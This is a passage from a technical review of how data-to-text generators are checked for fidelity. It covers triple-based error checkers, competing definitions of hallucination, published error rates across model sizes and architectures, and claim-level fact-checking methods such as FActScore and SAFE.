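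They produce an omission by adding a triple that the text does not mention. For example, they add (Strada, family friendly, no) to the data for a description of a coffee shop called Clowns. They produce an extra fact by deleting a triple that the text states, or by joining two related texts and keeping the data for only one. They produce an incorrect fact by replacing one part of a triple or reversing it, as when (Wildwood, price range, high) becomes (high, price range, Wildwood). A single example can combine several errors.

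The researchers inspected 180 of these examples. The intended error was present and correctly labelled in 169, but 26 also contained some other mismatch that had no label.

They then fine-tuned open models of various sizes and compared them with larger models that were only prompted with instructions and examples. The table shows F1 for each type of error on synthetic WebNLG examples held out from training. The last column is the average F1 across the three types (macro F1).

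| Checker | Model released | Extra | Omitted | Incorrect | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | April 2025 | 79.2 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | April 2025 | 69.7 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | November 2025 | 18.0 | 81.7 | 78.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | April 2025 | 16.8 | 30.8 | 64.1 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | April 2025 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 47.6 | 17.2 |

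The fine-tuned 8B model leads GPT-5.1 by almost 32 points, but about half of that lead comes from the scoring, which counts a triple only if all three parts exactly match the expected ones. A prompted model that finds an extra fact may not word it as WebNLG would, whereas the fine-tuned models were trained on thousands of WebNLG triples. With a looser comparison that gives partial credit for similar meaning, the macro averages are 95.6 for the fine-tuned model and 79.0 for GPT-5.1, whose score for extra facts rises from 18.0 to 72.8.

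The fine-tuned model has the same difficulty on a dataset it was not trained on. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on WebNLG alone and tested it on E2E, its score for extra facts was 27.7 with exact matching and 80.7 with the looser comparison. It often found the unsupported claim but wrote it in WebNLG's style.

### Natural errors

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues also tested the checkers on errors that nobody had planted. They took 60 pairs from KELM, a collection of about 18 million texts that the language model T5 (2019) generated from Wikidata triples. They chose pairs with rare predicates and a wide range of quality.

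| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | 95% interval for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 69.4 | 74.1 | 68.9 | 59.3–78.4 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 63.8 | 86.5 | 68.1 | 58.8–77.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 46.6 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 36.1–58.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned | 43.0 | 53.0 | 45.3 | 34.9–55.9 |

The lead over GPT-5.1 has disappeared. The two intervals cover almost the same range, so this test cannot show which checker is better.

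One reason is that the fine-tuned model was trained on texts that follow their triples closely, so it tends to treat looser phrasing as an error. For example, one KELM text places Rosewood in the Division of Farrer in New South Wales, and the triple's predicate is "located in the administrative territorial entity". The checker marked the sentence as incorrect, although the annotators saw nothing wrong with it. False alarms like this made up 74 percent of the 8B model's mistakes.

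The checker also misses distinctions that the synthetic errors rarely test. In one case, the writer Max Frisch received the Heinrich Heine Prize according to the data but was nominated for it according to the text, and the checker reported no error. By contrast, a model can learn to spot some synthetic errors without comparing the text with the data, because a triple such as (high, price range, Wildwood) looks wrong on its own.

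The results by model size support this explanation. Qwen3-14B had the highest macro F1 (91.7) on the synthetic WebNLG errors but scored 21 points below the 8B model on KELM. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues suspect that the larger model learned more of the patterns specific to how they constructed the errors.

The other reason is that GPT-5.1 probably lost less credit for its wording. On KELM, the annotators recorded overlooked additions as pieces of text, so they are very unlikely to have required exact triples.

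The KELM test may be slightly unfair to GPT-5.1. The researchers did the annotation themselves and built the list of errors by reviewing the output of four fine-tuned Qwen3 models and adding any errors these models had missed. They do not seem to have reviewed GPT-5.1's output in the same way, so a real error that only GPT-5.1 found may have counted as a false alarm.

Comparisons with human scores are mixed too. On one set of WebNLG texts, F1 from the fine-tuned 8B model correlated at 0.90 with human scores, against 0.79 for GPT-5.1 and 0.73 for the older entailment check. On individual texts from the 2020 WebNLG competition, all three correlations were between 0.62 and 0.63.

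Fine-tuning a small model has also worked for checking text against documents. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to judge single claims and explain its verdicts. During training, they rewarded an explanation if it led a weaker model to the right verdict. The fine-tuned model scored higher on average over 12 tasks than prompted versions of o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). But in these tasks the model only has to judge whether a given claim is supported, not find the claims or write them as triples.

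### Why extra facts are hardest to find

The checker can report an omitted or incorrect fact by copying a triple from its input. An extra fact has no triple in the input, so the checker has to find it in the text, separate it from the supported facts around it and write a triple for it. In the synthetic tests on WebNLG, every checker scored lower on extra facts than on incorrect ones.

People also find additions hard to judge. Crowd workers labelled E2E outputs as correct, missing content or adding content. On a scale where 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.37 for missing content and 0.10 for added content. Against these labels, the fine-tuned 8B model had an F1 of 75.7 for missing content and 23.3 for added content. The entailment check, which uses hand-written templates, did slightly better on both. Because the labels are so inconsistent, a low score is weak evidence that a checker is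 poor.

On KELM, the 8B model's F1 was higher for additions (70.0) than for omissions (60.0) or incorrect facts (58.7). With only 60 pairs, these differences could be due to chance.

A large model may also miss an added fact because it learned that fact in training. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four models from 2024 to describe every unsupported statement in news summaries. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), reached an F1 of 0.67. The researchers then sorted 150 missed errors from each model. For all four, the largest group was statements that were true but absent from the source. In one example, an article mentions a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary correctly adds the asteroid's name, Ryugu.

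To test whether these errors had gone undetected because the added details were true, the researchers replaced the details with false ones, such as a different city. Of the false versions, 88.1 percent were then detected. So a prompted model might well pass the claim that Marie Curie's husband was Pierre Curie, even if the data never mention him. A record lookup does not have this weakness, because it checks only whether the record is in the table.

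The same models also reported errors that were not there. They often listed facts missing from the summary as errors, although the prompt limited the check to what was in the summary.

### Reading tables out of basketball reports

XQDT's inputs are small, whereas a basketball game has 628 records. On KELM, the 8B model's F1 fell from 88 for pairs with two triples to 57 for pairs with six. For long reports, a language model could instead replace the extractor, turning the whole report into a table that a program would then compare with the box score.

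Researchers already use RotoWire to test this, with one table for the players and one for the teams, as *LLM driven Text-to-Table Generation through Sub-Tasks Guidance and Iterative Refinement* (2025) describes. *Map&Make* gives the share of the output that exactly matches the reference tables:

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Cells | Row names | Column names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0 | 18.5% | 47.3% | 27.9% |
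| GPT-4o (2024) | 1 | 56.6% | 88.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 0 | 33.6% | 21.9% | 51.9% |

A single example tripled GPT-4o's score for cells, probably by showing the model which column names the reference tables use rather than by making it three times better at reading basketball reports. The scores therefore depend on matching the column names as well as on reading the reports, and they understate how often the model connects a number with the right player and statistic. On a measure that gives credit for partly matching strings, the one-example score for cells is 76.2 percent.

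Scoring against reference tables can also penalise correct extraction. *Map&Make* proposes a method that produces additional columns, and only 45.4 percent of its cells matched the reference tables when it used GPT-4o with one example.

These figures are not comparable to the 94 percent precision of the older extraction networks, which choose from a fixed list of record types and never have to name a column. A developer using a language model for RG could put the list of types into the prompt. Both models in the table are from 2024, and current ones are probably more accurate.

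For some texts, extracting the stated figures is not enough, even if it is done perfectly. LiveSum, a collection of soccer commentaries, is harder than RotoWire because the commentary rarely contains the values that belong in the table, so a program has to work out the totals from the events.

### Repairing texts with a checker's output

A language model can use a list of labelled facts to revise a text. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues ran the fine-tuned 8B model on a generated text, gave the model's output to a second language model and asked for a revision. They repeated this up to three times.

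In one example, the data list the Velvet Underground album *The Quine Tapes* as coming after *Squeeze* and give its genre as rock. The generated text reversed the order of the albums and omitted the genre. In the first round, the checker reported only the missing genre. In the second, it also found the reversed order, and the text was correct after the revision that followed.

The average gains for generated text were tiny. The researchers started from the WebNLG outputs of Control Prefix, a strong 2022 system. After three rounds with Gemma 3 4B (March 2025) as the reviser, PARENT rose from 65.6 to 65.8 and BLEU fell from 53.8 to 53.7. These scores compare wording, so they don't reliably measure how many errors the revisions removed, but they show that Gemma's revisions did little damage. When Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) revised the texts using its own criticism, BLEU fell to 47.3.

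Repair worked much better on triples extracted from text. According to one sentence, the University of Burgundy has 27,400 students, of whom 16,800 are undergraduates. BT5, an extractor from 2020, gave 27,400 as the number of undergraduates and listed the university as its own affiliate. Three rounds of feedback corrected both mistakes and added the missing total number of students. Over the whole WebNLG test, BT5's exact F1 rose from 67.5 to as much as 74.1. A triple is easier to fix than a sentence because the reviser can replace one part without rewriting anything around it.

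*DTScribe* (2026) generates reports on digital twins, which are software models of physical systems. Adding rounds in which a language model judges the extracted facts improved accuracy by about 2 percent, but raised the processing time from 317.5 seconds to as much as 905.1 seconds. The more accurate facts did not consistently improve the next step of the process.

A mistaken finding can also lead the reviser to change a correct sentence. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues name this as a limitation, and they prompt the reviser to treat the data as authoritative and the findings as hints. As with RG, false alarms matter more as generators improve. The 8B checker reported a problem in about 11 percent of the E2E texts that people had judged correct.

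Repeated optimisation makes the checker's blind spots matter more. If a developer trains a generator to get high XQDT scores, the training does not reward it for distinguishing nominations from awards, since the checker accepted one for the other in the text about Max Frisch. The generator may also learn to copy the wording of the predicates, because looser phrasing sets off false alarms. The score would then go up even though the texts got stiffer and some errors remained. To notice this, the developer would have to evaluate the texts with a different checker or have people read a sample.

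## Fidelity to the data and hallucination

Many researchers call fidelity errors "hallucinations", but they disagree about what that word covers. The disagreement affects published error rates, because a true sentence with no support in the data counts as a hallucination under only some definitions.

### Competing definitions

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception that feels real but has no external stimulus. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), the comparison suits generated text because the text can seem to be based on a source when it is not. The survey's standard definition of hallucination is generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

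*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) explains that researchers often split hallucinated content into two types. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic ones add something that the source neither confirms nor rules out. In the survey's example of an extrinsic hallucination, a user asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and the model names the right author but adds that she "completed the manuscript in 1797". The data for checking the answer do not include that date, though the addition is arguably true, since Jane Austen finished a first version of the novel that year.

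Other definitions compare the text with the world instead of the source. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "faithfulness hallucination", where a text departs from its input, from "factuality hallucination", where it departs from real-world facts. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a hallucination as a confident incorrect response. Under this definition, a model that answers "I don't know" is not hallucinating, and neither is a generator that invents a team's next opponent and happens to be right. Only 35 percent of recent papers on the subject use this definition.

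*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that anyone who reports a hallucination should first specify the reference world (which determines what is true), the inputs the model could see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. The choice of reference world decides whether Llama 4 Scout hallucinated when it changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain from 2013, as given in the input, to 1620. The change is a hallucination if the input is the reference world, but if history is the reference world, 1620 is correct and a model that copied 2013 would be hallucinating.

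In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), Kees van Deemter compared several classifications of hallucination and omission and proposed a synthesis based on logic. Logic is appealing here because we can treat the data $D$ and the text $T$ as two statements and ask which entails the other.

| $D$ entails $T$ | $T$ entails $D$ | The text |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | states exactly what the data state |
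| yes | no | omits something |
| no | yes | adds something |
| no | no | omits and adds something, or contradicts the data |

The last row covers two different faults. A text that gives a player 28 points instead of 18 fails both tests, and so does a text that leaves out his points and adds his age. Separating these faults requires also checking whether the data and the text could both be true. Dušek and Kasner's entailment check runs the same two tests but does not separate the faults. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) cites a later study in which van Deemter and three colleagues tried a logic-based approach with human and language-model annotators.

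### Four sentences about one game

The game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns in Thomson and Reiter's demonstration text illustrates how a statement can be true but unsupported by the data, or supported but false. Marc Gasol scored 18 points for Memphis and Mike Conley scored 24. The Suns' next game was at home against the Sacramento Kings. Suppose the tables don't include the next game, and someone has mistyped Conley's 24 points as 42.

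| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The tables support it** | Marc Gasol scored 18 points. | Mike Conley scored 42 points. |
| **The tables do not support it** | The Suns will host the Sacramento Kings next. | The Suns will visit the Boston Celtics next. |

RG flags none of these sentences. Gasol's 18 points and Conley's 42 both match the table, and the original extractor has no record type for the next game. RG can flag a sentence only if the table holds a conflicting value. It would flag "Gasol scored 28 points", which belongs in the same category as the Celtics sentence. It would also flag the true sentence "Conley scored 24 points", because the faulty table lists 42.

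Omission checks don't flag any of the four either, because they look for input facts missing from the text, such as Isaiah Thomas's 15 points for Phoenix.

Human fact-checkers flag different cells depending on their instructions. Annotators who compare the text with the tables flag the bottom row, which contains the Kings and the Celtics. Annotators who compare it with the real world, as Thomson and Reiter's did, flag the right-hand column, which contains Conley's 42 points and the Celtics.

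The same sentence can also change category when the input data changes. For example, if a developer adds each team's next game to the tables, the sentence about the Kings becomes supported.

### Is a lucky guess an error?

Thomson and Reiter discuss the Celtics sentence as a case where the two standards could conflict. A system without data on the next game must have invented the opponent, and they call the sentence "pure hallucination". But they would not have counted it as an error if the Suns really had been due to visit Boston.

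They think this standard is closer to what users want. It is also easier to apply, because annotators who know basketball can use their own knowledge and any website they like, without checking whether each familiar fact is in the input. Some systems also receive data from earlier games, so under a data-based standard the researchers would have to show annotators a different set of tables for each system.

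Their second example is a reasonable inference. Suppose the data say that the Grizzlies played at home but do not name the city. A generator that writes "in Memphis" will nearly always be right, although the league sometimes moves a home game abroad. The phrase is always an error under the data-based standard, but under the real-world standard it is an error only if the game was played somewhere else.

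The argument for the data-based standard is that a developer wants to know how the system will behave on the next game. If a generator picks a weekday at random for each of 700 reports, it will be right in about 100. Under the real-world standard, those 100 are correct and only the other 600 or so are errors, although the same fault produced all 700. Dhingra and colleagues had their raters apply this standard to the WikiBio sentences.

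The choice of standard matters more when more of the unsupported statements are true. A random guess at the next opponent is right about once in 29 times, so the two standards give almost the same count, but they give nearly opposite counts for "in Memphis". Unsupported statements from older neural generators were mostly false. Thomson and Reiter say that even the statements their annotators could not check usually seemed to be errors. Large language models encode far more facts about the world, so more of their additions are probably true, and the choice of standard now makes a bigger difference to their scores.

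Neither standard is enough for a developer deciding whether to release a system. A true addition to a sports report does the reader no harm, but it shows that the system states things that are not in its data. A system that does this in a medical summary may add a symptom the patient never had.

Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to treating hallucination as a yes-or-no property. If a summary of a consultation wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas wrongly saying that the patient's wife was vomiting probably changes nothing. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be better if fewer of its hallucinations are harmful.

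He also argues that a literally true statement is a hallucination if it leads the reader to believe something false. This would include context errors in basketball reports, such as the sentence that makes Isaiah Thomas look like a Memphis player. That sentence would go in the top left cell of the grid above, with Gasol's 18 points.

It is sometimes unclear whether a statement is faithful to the data. Readers disagreed about whether a team's "frontcourt did most of the damage", because some take the frontcourt to be three players and others two. A tourist attraction 10 kilometres away may or may not be "close". In a medical example from a comment below Reiter's article, a summary may mention insulin dependence if the notes record type 1 diabetes, but not if they record only type 2. The annotator needs medical knowledge to tell a valid inference from a hallucination.

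### How often recent generators make errors

Published error rates are based on different texts, definitions of an error and counting methods. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, tested three open models of that time, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr. They downloaded new data from public websites so that the models could not have seen it in training, and gave no examples in the prompts. More than 80 percent of the outputs contained at least one error of meaning, according to both human annotators and a metric based on GPT-4.

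That figure is now history, and it was never the share of statements that were wrong. If each of a text's $n$ statements is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If a text makes 20 statements and each independently has an 8 percent chance of being wrong, the text has an 81 percent chance of containing at least one error. A measure that counts any text with an error as wrong can therefore report "80 percent wrong" even when most statements are right, and at the same error rate per statement, longer texts will look worse.

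Rates on short texts are much lower. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) had six experts check outputs for 100 WebNLG inputs. Llama 3.3 added unsupported facts in 5 percent of its texts and omitted something in 6 percent. BART, an older fine-tuned model, added facts in 40 percent. The paper's own system is a set of rules that language models wrote as code. The experts found no added facts in its texts, but with only 100 texts, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

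#### Model size

The main finding of *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size* (Mahapatra, Roy and Garain, 2025) is that inconsistency falls quickly as models grow to about 3 or 4 billion parameters and then levels off. The title seems to say the opposite, that larger models are much worse.

They fine-tuned 19 models from three families (Pythia, OPT and BLOOM), with between 70 million and 13 billion parameters, on five collections of short texts. Four automatic metrics scored each model's consistency with the data from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score from 1 to get inconsistency. They then compared two curves for its relation to model size $x$:

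$$F(x) = C e^{\beta x} + D \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x) = A x^{\alpha} + B.$$

The exponential curve usually fitted better than the power law. In the well-behaved cases, $\beta$ was between −1.8 and −0.6. If $x$ is in billions of parameters, the inconsistency above the floor $D$ halves with every additional 0.4 to 1.2 billion parameters.

The evidence for this exact shape is weak. Each curve has three free parameters and is fitted to only five to eight models. For BLOOM, both curves often failed a goodness-of-fit test. Even the direction of the trend depended on how the models chose words. Larger models were more consistent with random sampling, but when the models always chose the likeliest words, inconsistency rose with size on E2E and on ViGGO, a video game dataset. Mahapatra and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have overfitted these narrow subjects, or that choosing likely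 words reinforces errors in the training texts.

The levelling off may also come from the metrics. If a metric gives flawless texts an average of 0.9, inconsistency cannot fall below 0.1 however good the generator is. The study had no human ratings that could rule this out.

The 2026 experiment by Kochelka and colleagues suggests that the point where larger models stop improving fidelity depends on the task. In English, their small, medium and large models averaged 4.70, 4.94 and 4.97 out of 5 for fidelity, so larger models had little room to improve. In Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers, the averages were 1.43, 4.29 and 4.85. Part of that gap reflects outputs in the wrong language, which the scoring also penalised.

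#### Five kinds of data

In 2026, Song and colleagues reused the five kinds of data from Kasner and Dušek's study with newer models. They wanted to train a small model to do well without human-written texts. They used distillation, in which a large model wrote texts about the new data and a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned from them. GPT-5.1 then marked the errors in 100 outputs per subject. The table shows the average number of errors per text.

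| Generator | Wikidata entries | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distilled (best overall version) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distilled (best version for each subject) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.01 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

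The best single version of the small distilled model beats both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B on three of the five subjects. The paper claims four, but that count comes from the last row of the results table, which combines several versions of the model, each picked after the results were in. Some of the winning margins are also small. On Wikidata entries, the scores are 0.10 and 0.12, which means 10 errors against 12 in 100 texts.

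Whether the distilled model hallucinates less also depends on whether misreported facts count as hallucinations. Averaged over the five subjects, it made 0.05 statements per text that could not be confirmed from the data, compared with 0.53 for the same small model without training. But it got 1.13 facts per text wrong, while the three large models got between 0.14 and 0.50 wrong. It misreported the data especially often in weather forecasts.

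The total error counts are more reliable than this breakdown. GPT-5.1's ranking of the systems had a correlation above 0.90 with that of human annotators. The annotators agreed well with each other about incorrect facts (0.81, where 1 is perfect) but poorly about statements that were uncheckable or misleading.

#### Diffusion models

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a sequence of blanks and fills them in over many steps, using the words on both sides. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) tested whether such models stay closer to their data. The inputs came from ToTTo, a dataset in which each text should describe a few highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table. An entailment model estimated how likely the table was to support each generated text.

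Putting five examples in the prompt of LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, raised BLEU from 11.3 to 22.0 but lowered the average entailment score from 0.78 to 0.52. Fine-tuning LLaDA and giving it one example produced the highest BLEU score in the study, 24.2, but an entailment score of only 0.36.

These numbers show that BLEU and fidelity can move in opposite directions. The paper does not fully explain why, but its examples suggest a cause. One input contains only a year, the film *Kids in Love* and the role of Evelyn. The reference text names the actress, Alma Jodorowsky, but LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams played the part. If the examples in the prompt also named people missing from their tables, the model learned from them to supply a name, much as older generators learned to guess the day from RotoWire texts that mention weekdays missing from the data.

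The comparison between types of model is much weaker. Merimi and colleagues read 30 outputs per model and found 47 percent of LLaDA's faithful, but none from GPT-2 or GPT-Neo, older models that write from left to right. Those two often went off topic, while LLaDA more often got a name wrong. But LLaDA is at least six times as large as GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and larger still compared with GPT-2, which has 117 million. MDLM, another diffusion model, has 0.6 billion parameters, and its entailment scores were between 0.19 and 0.27, mostly below GPT-2's. The difference therefore probably comes from size and training rather than diffusion, and the researchers warn against extending their results to whole classes of models.

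The entailment model also classified additions as contradictions. For another film, the input table named no actor, and both versions of LLaDA invented one. The entailment model gave a probability above 0.999 that the texts contradicted the table.

#### Data that the model does not believe

The corrected date of the White Mountain battle suggests that a model may distort data that contradict what it learned in training. Kochelka and colleagues tested how general this is. They took facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and made two altered versions of each. The counterfactual version substituted another real person, place or date, and the fictional version substituted an invented one. The nine models described all three versions in four languages, and another model, Kimi K3, was the main judge of fidelity.

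Across 912 matched sets of facts, the counterfactual versions scored only 0.049 points lower than the true ones on the five-point scale, and the fictional versions scored 0.030 lower. Another prompt, which told the models to treat the data as authoritative and not to correct it, changed the average by just 0.012.

The estimated size of the counterfactual penalty depends on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same texts and put the penalty at 0.177, more than three times Kimi's estimate. The researchers trusted Kimi because it agreed better with their own ratings. On texts they had not used to adjust the judge's prompt, agreement was 0.71 for Kimi and 0.35 for DeepSeek. The judges differed even more in the kinds of error they reported. When large models described facts that they took to be counterfactual, Kimi found unsupported information in 0.7 percent of texts and DeepSeek in 10.7 percent.

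Even Kimi's small penalty may not be real. Kimi's scores were higher than the human annotators' by 0.35 points on true facts and by 0.16 on counterfactual ones. The gap between these two biases, 0.19, is about four times the penalty. One cannot simply subtract it, because the annotated sample contained more difficult texts than usual, but a bias of that size could account for the whole penalty.

The result therefore supports the paper's conclusion that disbelief has little effect on average, at least for facts like these. It is a weaker test of disbelief itself, because the models often could not tell which facts were false. For example, a model has no basis for disbelieving a false detail about a village if its training data contained nothing about that village. When asked to classify the inputs as true, counterfactual or fictional, the largest models were right 52 to 54 percent of the time,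 and the smallest did little better than the 33 percent expected by chance.

Better-known facts, or obviously impossible ones, may cause more trouble. In one case, Llama 4 Scout rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. A fairer test would compare texts about facts that each model can be shown to recall with texts about altered versions of those facts.

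### Checking text that has no table

Most generated text has no source table, but one can still extract its facts and look for support elsewhere. Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019) developed an early version of this approach in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*. They paired Wikipedia text with Wikidata, a database of facts about the same subjects, and trained models to extract subject–relation–object triples from whole pages. The pairing provided training labels automatically, as box scores had for basketball.

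The metric compares the triples in a generated summary with those in a reference text. Goodrich and colleagues found that it correlated better with human judgments of accuracy than ROUGE, a measure of word overlap common in summarisation. It resembles CS more than RG, so a true fact loses credit if the reference omits it.

Such an extractor is also limited to a fixed set of relations. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023, instead uses a language model to split a text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. "Marie Curie was a physicist from Warsaw" becomes "Marie Curie was a physicist" and "Marie Curie was from Warsaw". A program retrieves passages about each fact from a knowledge source, usually Wikipedia, and a language model decides whether they support it. The score is the share of supported facts, which is RG precision measured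 against an encyclopedia instead of the table. In the original study, human annotators found support for only 58 percent of the facts in biographies written by the ChatGPT of the time.

SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the fixed source with Google Search. A language model splits the answer into facts, rewrites each one to make sense alone, sends search queries and checks the fact against the results. On about 16,000 facts, its verdicts matched those of crowd workers 72 percent of the time. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

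A share of supported facts rewards very short answers, just as RG precision does. Wei and colleagues therefore added a kind of recall. If an answer has $S$ supported facts and $N$ unsupported ones, and the user wants about $K$ facts, then

$$P = \frac{S}{S + N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right),$$

and the final score is the F1 of the two. An answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported facts has a precision of 0.80. If $K$ is 64, its recall is 0.63 and its F1 is 0.70.

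This recall measures how many facts an answer gives, regardless of their importance. Forty trivial facts about Marie Curie count as much as forty important ones, and an answer that never mentions radium is not specifically penalized for that. An open question comes with no list of what the answer should contain, whereas an E2E input provides one for a restaurant description.

Without a complete database, a checker also can't treat a missing fact as false. A box score has one number for Howard's points, so any other number is wrong. But Wikipedia may not mention where a minor politician went to school, and a true statement about it will then count as unsupported. The generator will therefore seem to hallucinate more about people with short articles, even if its statements about them are just as accurate. Searching the whole web reduces the problem but brings in pages that are outdated, mistaken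 or about another person with the same name.

The unit of counting also becomes uncertain in open text. A table's columns determine what one fact is, but in open text that depends on the language model used to split the text into claims, so two splitters can give the same biography different scores. These methods also rely on another model's judgment about whether a passage supports a claim, whereas RG compares two numbers exactly.

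Some methods look for signs of hallucination in the model instead. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* tested 14 such methods on two language models and found that they mostly measured expressed uncertainty. They gave higher hallucination scores to answers like "I don't know" than to confident errors, whereas a reader needs the errors to score higher.

An internal contradiction is one of the few errors that a checker can find without an outside source. Reiter cites a medical summary that contains both the phrase "no family history of bowel issues" and a statement that the patient's father had colon cancer. At least one of these must be false.
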